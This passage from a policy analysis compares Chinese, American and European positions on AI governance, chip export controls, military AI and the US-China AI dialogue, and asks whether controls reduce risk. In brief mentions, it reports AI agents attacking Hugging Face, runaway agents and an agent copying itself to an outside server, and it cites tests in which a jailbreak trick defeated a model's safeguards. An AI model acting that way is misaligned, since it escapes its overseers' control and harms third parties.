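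Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the U.S. bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own industrial interest, because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. French trade minister Nicolas Forissier said that all the EU's instruments remained available, but that France wouldn't "react impulsively".

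The EU's legal objection to American overreach predates the dispute over chips. In 1996 the EU passed a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on third countries. China's Commerce Ministry adopted similar rules in 2021, so European and Chinese companies can both face conflicts between American law and their own.

Unlike Beijing, which denies that the American controls have a genuine security purpose, the EU accepts that purpose and wants a say in how to achieve it. Šefčovič said after the ministers' meeting that the EU shared the American goal of stopping the misuse of advanced technologies that threaten "our common security", but that allies had to agree on controls between them rather than have them imposed. ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to discuss the subject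 "as close allies".

Xinhua's report quoted Šefčovič's line about agreement and his offer of closer coordination with Washington but left out his remark about a shared goal, so a reader wouldn't learn from it that he supports the aim of the controls. Global Times, usually the cruder of the two, printed the remark but still framed the dispute as resistance to a campaign to contain China.

The Dutch parliament's objection is even further from China's. In a letter to Congress, its members argued that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). They were advising an ally on how to keep China behind. A Chinese official can quote the letter as evidence that the bill is foolish, but it doesn't show that Europe opposes the American lead.

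European governments have also accused China of economic coercion. In 2023 the EU adopted a law that lets it retaliate against such pressure. The best-known recent example at the time was China's blocking of Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. If the EU used the law against the United States over ASML, it would be applying a measure designed largely with China in mind to its main ally.

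### The positions side by side

| | Chinese government | US government | US labs | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules for developers** | Has them: generative AI rules, August 2023 | No general law: executive order disclaiming licensing, June 2026 | Divided: Amodei's essay asks for compulsory tests, June 2026; Meta rejects the EU code, Euronews, July 2025 | Enforces them: European Commission, August 2026 | Relies on existing regulators: white paper, March 2023 |
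| **Chip controls** | Condemns American ones: Commerce Ministry, November 2026 | Extends them: remote-access rule, November 2026 | Anthropic wants them tighter: Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Has its own and wants allies to agree on others: Šefčovič in Xinhua, December 2026 | Controls some chip technology: export regulations, April 2024 |
| **Open weights** | Promotes them: Xi's keynote, July 2026 | Encourages American ones: AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Divided: OpenAI's gpt-oss release, August 2025; Anthropic's warning about removable safeguards, May 2026 | Allows them, with full duties for systemic-risk models: Arab48, October 2026 | Tests them: institute's work on Kimi K3, July 2026 |
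| **Role of the UN** | Wants it as the main forum: Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Rejects central control: Kratsios at the Security Council, September 2025 | Anthropic would start with a coalition of democracies: Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Supports UN work alongside other forums: Paris statement, February 2025 | Joined the consensus for a scientific panel: General Assembly, August 2025 |
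| **Human rights** | Covers privacy but not free expression: Action Plan, July 2025 | Warns of authoritarian surveillance: Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Anthropic would make rejecting AI repression a condition of joining: Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Bans social scoring and some biometric surveillance: AI Act prohibitions, February 2025 | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention: September 2024 |

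The column for American labs relies heavily on Anthropic because it has published the most detailed positions. Anthropic's positions shouldn't stand in for those of the other labs, which disagree about regulation and open weights and have written much less about the UN.

The EU's position on binding rules and multilateral forums is closer to China's stated position than to that of the United States. The EU thinks governments should impose legal duties on developers, and most of its members accept a UN role that the United States voted against. But European governments also work through the G7 and the Council of Europe, where China isn't a member, and their support for the UN doesn't amount to support for China's programme. Britain agrees with its neighbours about international discussion but is closer to the United States on domestic rules because it has no general AI law.

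European governments side with the United States against China on rights, surveillance and security, and their laws are in some respects stricter than America's. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and, with exceptions, real-time biometric identification by police in public places. The bans also apply to Europe's own authorities. Vance warned in Paris about what authoritarian governments do, but he didn't propose comparable limits on American authorities.

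The Dutch and the Japanese have joined the American effort to restrict China's access to chip-making equipment, partly under pressure and partly out of concern for their own security. The Dutch government therefore sympathises with China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction, but not with its demand to buy the machines freely. Reuters reports that Congress may pass the MATCH Act this month as part of the annual defence bill. The Dutch government would then have 150 days to adopt American restrictions as its own or let Washington apply them to ASML. China would lose access to the same machines either way, but in the second case the Netherlands would also lose the power to decide.

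## Military AI and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Chinese ministries mostly criticise Washington's restrictions on other countries' access to AI, but in March 2026 the Defence Ministry criticised how the American armed forces use it. Two months later the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, and by late November Xi and Trump had met three times that year.

### What the Defence Ministry said about the American military

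On 11 March, a reporter asked Defence Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran (China Daily, 2026). Jiang said that giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death" would erode ethical restraints and accountability in war, and might cause humans to lose control of the technology. In his most widely reported remark, he said the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true" (TRT World, *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, 2026).

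In the Defence Ministry's Chinese text, Jiang also objected to using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty and to seeking absolute military hegemony through a lead in AI. The complaint about sovereignty doesn't depend on AI, because if the operation against Venezuela was unlawful, it would have been just as unlawful with human analysts choosing the targets. The complaint about accountability is stronger, because it is hard to say who is to blame when an officer follows a machine's bad advice.

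The question arose from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, and had cleared Elon Musk's Grok for classified work, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world*. Anthropic, which Global Times would accuse six months later of following a Cold War script, had therefore lost government business over a limit close to the one Jiang was demanding. The Pentagon said it wanted AI for all lawful purposes and that a supplier shouldn't decide which of those to allow. "Unrestricted" overstates this position because the laws of war and the Pentagon's own rules would still apply, although the government can change its own rules.

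### The weapons China would ban

China told the UN in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its diplomats work mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In a December 2021 position paper, China asked countries to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

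A working paper of 2022 shows how little China would prohibit. It divides autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and would ban only the unacceptable ones, which have at least these five characteristics:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
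- They learn on their own and develop abilities that people didn't expect.

A weapon that lacks even one of these is outside the ban. For example, a swarm of drones might fly to a district, pick out vehicles and attack them without anyone approving the strikes. China's definition doesn't cover the swarm if an operator can call it back, or if the software attacks only what it takes to be military vehicles, however often it is wrong. Few generals would want a weapon that they couldn't switch off, and international law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so China would give up almost nothing by signing such a treaty.

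A Chinese diplomat could reply that a narrow ban is more likely to be adopted than a broad one, and that the paper also says "acceptable" weapons should stay under human control. Jiang made a similar demand in March for all relevant weapon systems. But no treaty backs that wider principle, and Beijing criticises American policy on roughly the same grounds.

Chinese diplomats also sound calmer at the UN than Jiang did in Beijing, and American military officials could largely share the position they take there. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, described military AI as an irreversible trend and stressed preventing its risks, according to Fudan University (2026).

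### American policy and three summits

The United States has long opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Its main rule on them is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. The imaginary swarm could therefore be legal in the United States after review, and the Chinese ban would not cover it either. The two governments are closer on this than Jiang's film reference suggests, although China has not published a comparable directive for its own forces.

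Both governments have also taken part in summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. The summits produce non-binding political statements. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first, a short and general "call to action". A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

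| Commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led declaration on responsible military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Has not endorsed |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

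Up to 2024, China's record was weaker than America's. Its preference for the UN doesn't fully explain this, because the Hague summit wasn't a UN meeting either. The Seoul blueprint was more specific, calling among other things for human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons. Since then, the Trump administration has brought the American record down to China's level. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called in July 2026 for pragmatic talks between the two countries.

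### From Geneva to the first session

Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, an analysis from mid-2026, calls the Lima affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by then.

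Both governments included the Lima understanding in their published accounts of the meeting, so each can quote it to the other. The understanding covers only the decision to launch, which a human must make. That person may still rely on an AI system to judge whether the missiles on the radar are real. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement and took this as an early sign that the two sides weren't equally ready.

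The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on the 24th, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported on the same briefing and added that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* describes the talks planned for November as "inaugural". But in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House promised the "next exchange" by November, which fits the Chinese account better.

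After that session, Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two countries to agree on protocols for the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents and said that the labs could slow down whenever they liked.

Xi arrived in Washington days later for a state visit and said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted Xi's remark as showing some openness to limits, which is more plausible than Trump's account of China's position.

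The summit formally established the dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs.

According to the White House's account, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted the new term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which announced the dialogue the same day, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

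Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such talks would be useful even without agreement on limits, because a test for dangerous biological knowledge works equally well on Chinese and American models. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the second session would be on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

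### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued the remote-access rule. According to China's account, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI. The account also repeated the phrase about keeping AI always under human control. NDTV reported that the United States had not yet published its own account.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails" and said that Xi also wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's Epoch Times report *Bessent* (2026).

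No published text contains the military agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese phrase is compatible with what Bessent described, but it refers to AI in general and doesn't mention armies. Bessent was in the room and had little reason to invent a promise that Beijing could deny, so the leaders may well have said something of the kind to each other. Still, after the "super intelligence" episode, it would be unwise to treat an American description of an agreement as China's commitment.

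Even Bessent's own words leave the content uncertain, because in the same interview he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a human in every military decision that AI makes, while the second would let drones choose all the targets once a general had ordered an offensive.

"Involved" is a weak word too. Suppose that an AI system proposes 300 targets in a ten-hour shift, and one officer has to approve or reject each of them. That officer has

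600 ÷ 300 = 2 minutes

per target, to check the evidence, look for civilians and consider whether the strike is worth it. A human is involved in every decision, but the machine makes most of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said that China's military wants AI precisely to make decisions faster than its enemies.

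Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They haven't defined a "major" action either. Even a treaty would be difficult to verify, because a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step.

The two countries' armed forces met in Shanghai that week to discuss how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. China's Defence Ministry did not mention AI in its account of the meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The Shenzhen understanding will affect what soldiers do only if officials like these turn it into rules. Meanwhile, American plans are moving towards more autonomy. On 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended,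 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports.

### The people who know and the people who decide

The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier for finance and trade lead the AI dialogue, and neither commands military forces or tests AI models. Asia Society calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap" and thinks it may hold the talks back sooner than mistrust does.

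In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department, knows the most about how to test frontier models. Several leading labs voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it can't stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

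The security agencies have more power, but mostly over cyber threats. Bessent has Trump's confidence but only a small staff, and his department has rarely dealt with AI. Nuclear risks are an exception. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so they have both the knowledge and a clear official role.

China has a similar problem. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the country on AI but has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the cyberspace regulator, the security ministries or the army. The Commerce Ministry has power over trade but not over the military. Scientists at places such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory test models but have no authority to negotiate. China's nearest counterpart to CAISI is a network of institutes, several of which test models, but the network itself doesn't.

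This could stall even a modest agreement, such as one on when an AI incident is serious enough to report. Bessent and He could agree that "serious" incidents count, but somebody would then have to decide whether an agent that copies itself to one outside server qualifies. The experts who could answer that can't commit their governments, and the security agencies that would have to disclose the incident may not want to.

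Asia Society recommends that talks start with risks both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It thinks chemical, biological and nuclear dangers may be the most promising early subject, because neither country wants knowledge of such weapons to reach third parties. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss while each country suspects the other of carrying them out.

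The argument about bureaucracy has limits, since governments can create an office quickly when they want one, and Asia Society itself accepts that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental. But the Geneva talks support the argument. They had both presidents' backing yet led to no working process, partly because the diplomats who ran them had no technical institutions to hand the work to.

### How the chip dispute affects the talks

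The AI dialogue is held through the trade negotiation channel, so the people discussing runaway agents also discuss tariffs and chips. This has kept the talks going so far. In a video call on 6 November, He Lifeng expressed serious concern to Bessent about recent American restrictions, but the two sides agreed to keep using the trade channel, according to Xinhua. The arrangement also gives Beijing an easy way to retaliate, since it could cancel an AI session to protest against a chip rule. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

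Export controls also hinder the technical work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutes able to evaluate models, has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2025, which would complicate its participation. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to judge its safety. Asia Society points out that this argument can sound like a request for American technology in Washington.

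The incident channel could run into the same trouble. For example, a Chinese company might lose control of an agent in a Malaysian data centre where it has rented more chips than the remote-access rule allows without a licence. Reporting the accident to Washington would mean reporting the data centre's supplier for a possible violation, so Beijing might well prefer to say nothing until the damage was obvious. This is a practical example of the objection that holding back a rival undermines cooperation. A promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls would partly address it.

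Chips are also one of Beijing's reasons for talking. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (May 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that China wanted to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said after Shenzhen that China needed to stop the "spiral" of controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. If these assessments are right, Beijing values the AI dialogue partly as a way to protect its chip supply, so its interest in safety may be harder to judge from its attendance.

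### Why the criticism and the talks go on together

Chinese officials often criticise and cooperate at the same time. On 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked visiting Americans for more dialogue on AI while opposing the overuse of security arguments, according to VOV's Vietnamese-language report *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Three days later spokesperson Mao Ning objected to exclusive groupings in AI and said in the same answer that the two sides were in contact about the leaders' meeting, according to China News Service. The ministries attacked the remote-access rule on 17 November, and Xi welcomed Trump with a hug the next day.

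The statements make more sense as a record of China's objections and demands than as warnings that talks would end, because the talks continued each time. They show Washington what Beijing would like in return for cooperation, above all looser chip controls, and they show other governments that China hasn't accepted the American rules by talking with the people who made them. They also carry little risk for Beijing, because they avoid criticizing Trump, whose goodwill it needs.

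The complaints may still be sincere, since governments negotiate with rivals they distrust. Chinese officials may believe that the chip controls are meant to contain China and still want a telephone line in case an AI agent escapes. On the American side, Bessent praised the agreement with Xi in the same interview in which he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that America must stay ahead.

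Jiang's remarks about *The Terminator* are harder to read as bargaining, because they contain no request that Washington could easily meet in a trade negotiation. They seem better suited to audiences in other countries, where American operations in Venezuela and Iran were unpopular. Beijing could show that it also meant the remarks as policy by putting Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement in writing. Bessent says Xi has already accepted it, and the text would commit both the American and Chinese militaries to the human control that Jiang demanded.

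## Do chip controls reduce risk or only preserve a lead?

The American case for chip controls depends on three claims: that the controls slow Chinese frontier AI, that slowing it makes the world safer, and that the harm to diplomacy and to other countries is acceptable. In arguing that the controls are a form of containment, Beijing accepts the first claim and rejects the other two. Many researchers have tried to measure how far behind China is. There is much less evidence on whether the delay makes anyone safer, and a good deal of it comes from governments and companies with a stake in the answer.

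### How much compute China has

The most detailed public count of China's computing power is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026. It converts every kind of chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents by peak speed and estimates a total of 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Where the chips come from | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
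|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rental in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

The total is about 14 per cent of what the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 15 per cent for China and about 70 per cent for the United States. Both comparisons rely on data from the research group Epoch AI, so they aren't independent.

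The smuggling figure is especially uncertain. It comes from assigning a range to each unknown and having a computer draw from those ranges 200,000 times. After news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion in Nvidia chips to China, the estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from how much computing Chinese companies seem to need and reached almost the same figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any moment. If only 10 per cent are, the estimate doubles.

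The amount of compute China rents is also uncertain. The Institute for Progress put it at about 24 per cent of the country's total compute by the end of 2026, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026).

By ChinaTalk's figures, about two-thirds of China's compute comes from foreign chips, nearly all of them American designs, so the controls have had gaps from the start. Nvidia sold China about 116,000 H800s, which were nearly as good as the banned H100, before Washington stopped the sales in October 2023. From then until April 2025, it sold about 1.5 million H20s, which are much slower but still good at running trained models. Most people understood renting chips to be legal until November 2026.

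Chinese companies can probably use the rented chips for large training runs. Techzine cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia by late 2025. ChinaTalk doubts that large runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but engineers can send the data once and leave the job running. If Washington ended every rental, China would have about 1.8 million H100 equivalents left, or 9 per cent of the world total.

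### Huawei's output

China's own chips are the part of its supply that Washington can't cut off directly. Huawei dominates this domestic supply, with about 1.25 million Ascend chips that on paper match some 700,000 H100s. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether the Ascend chips reach their advertised speed in practice.

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans which projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it had a reason to choose a low figure. But specifications reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also put Huawei well behind. Its coming Ascend 950DT chip peaks at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, depending on the task.

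Chinese reports of progress can still be true. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), but Washington had largely excluded the leading supplier from that market.

Training models is the hardest task for Chinese chips. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei hardware, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek and Z.ai have since worked with Huawei on better systems. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs.

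### How far behind the models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a delay, by asking how old the best American model was when a new Chinese one matched it. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index for this. The American government's testing body, CAISI, uses a method from school exams. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that the model solves the task is then

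1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On the scale CAISI publishes, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI followed up with its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute made its own comparison, which NDTV reported in July in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

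| Measured by | Chinese models | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| British institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

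CAISI has a stake in the comparison because it works for a government that wants to be ahead. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests are private, so developers can't prepare for them. DeepSeek also has a stake, and on the tests it chose, V4 came out only about two months behind.

The press has also reported much smaller gaps. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent in October, with DeepSeek scoring 81.1 on the LiveBench tests and Anthropic 83.4. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called this the lowest on record. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index. Stanford used scores from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary, so a percentage difference between two scores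 means little.

The percentage gap between two models also depends on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on a mathematics competition, where GPT-5.5 got a perfect score, and 39 points behind on difficult hacking challenges. The harder tests are more relevant here because chip controls are meant to prevent dangerous abilities.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The British figures show it narrowing. CAISI's chart shows it widening, but in May The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, showed it roughly constant. By late November the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model scored 47, though the company had just changed some of its tests.

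### Whether the controls cause the delay

Export controls may not have caused Chinese labs' delay of about half a year. Fudan University puts private AI investment in the United States at roughly 23 times China's, so Chinese labs might well have trailed without any controls.

The gap in compute is also far larger than the gap in results. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many. Kimi scored only 2.4 points lower on Epoch's index, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. The Grok figure is speculative, and distillation may have helped Kimi. Even so, having far less compute seems to have delayed Moonshot by months rather than years.

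Chinese AI developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". In November, sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its foreign compute, and that chips in China can't fill the gap. The Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also says that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may slip into 2027.

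This is the best evidence so far that the controls can slow Chinese AI, but the sources are anonymous, and a company whose model is late may want to blame Washington for the delay. The sources also blame American labs' defences against distillation. One says Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese labs' talent and to their getting around the controls by smuggling chips, renting computing power and distilling American models. That may be right, but it makes the claim that the controls work hard to test, because a large gap would count as evidence for it and a small one can be explained by evasion.

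### Did scarcity make Chinese AI more efficient?

Critics argue that the controls led Chinese companies to do more with fewer resources. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this in research papers and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted "forks", the copies that developers make of a project to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards ways of training and running models cheaply.

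Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and there are other possible causes. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first controls and changed what the field worked on. Both governments had also encouraged open-source AI before the controls. Publishing weights is an obvious way for a lesser-known company to win users, with or without the controls.

Chinese labs' efficiency gains are real. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But American labs can adopt the methods that Chinese labs publish and apply them on many more chips. Anthropic adds that finding new methods takes a lot of computing because researchers must run experiments. Efficiency probably offset some, but not all, of the damage the controls did to Chinese labs.

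### Why China hesitated to buy the H200

In May 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 by about ten Chinese companies, of up to 75,000 chips each. By 25 May Nvidia had delivered none, according to Fudan University. This seems at odds with the claim that Chinese labs are very short of chips, since they should then have rushed to buy the H200 when Washington allowed it.

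The approvals were large. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so

10 × 75,000 = 750,000

chips would have increased China's total compute, as ChinaTalk estimates it, by more than a quarter. They would also have exceeded all its earlier legal purchases combined.

Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. Beijing has good reason to want that, since American supporters of the sales hoped to keep China dependent on American chips.

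Writers at Fudan University think this account confuses cause and effect. They point to the American conditions, under which Washington takes a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. Someone could tamper with them there or install a backdoor. By accepting those terms, China would also recognise Washington's right to set rules for its supply. A buyer who builds a data centre around the H200 has no assurance that the next administration will license replacements.

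Both accounts are probably partly right, but Chinese buyers and their government should be considered separately. Chinese companies evidently want American chips, because they rent them in Malaysia and buy smuggled ones. A company that rents out chips in Malaysia can also spy on its customers, so backdoors can't be the main worry for every Chinese company. Fear of backdoors is a more persuasive explanation for a state bank or a telecom network.

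The timing also supports the view that Beijing's own policy matters most. Semafor reported that Beijing was already warning companies against Nvidia's H20 in August 2025, before the H200 conditions existed, although Beijing cited security and quality even then. On this reading, part of China's chip shortage results from Beijing's own policy, which weakens its complaint about the H200 but not about the newer chips that Washington won't sell.

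### What a delay could do for safety

The argument that a lead allows time for safety work has two parts. The first, which Amodei makes, is that American labs can slow down only if they are well ahead. The second is that a powerful model is more dangerous if the lab that controls it takes fewer precautions.

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs, and CAISI is part of the American government, but others can repeat such tests because the model's weights are public.

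More recent results are mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and that publicly known attacks never took control of it when it worked as an agent. But it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove its refusals.

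The delay can help defenders by giving them a few months' head start in fixing software. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was in February. For those four months, people could get that level of skill only from companies that could watch for misuse and close accounts. Meanwhile, defenders could use the American models to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic, which was advertising its own product, says that the makers of the Firefox browser, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April than in the whole of 2025.

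If the controls lengthen that head start, they reduce risk regardless of Washington's motive. The finding by Jin and colleagues complicates this, because if scarcity also pushed Chinese labs to publish their weights, the controls delay each model but make it more likely that criminals can download it once it is released. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

### What a lead does to the race

It is much harder to establish whether a lead makes American labs more careful. Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that no lead will feel large enough, because Americans also see China's engineers, electricity and data as threats.

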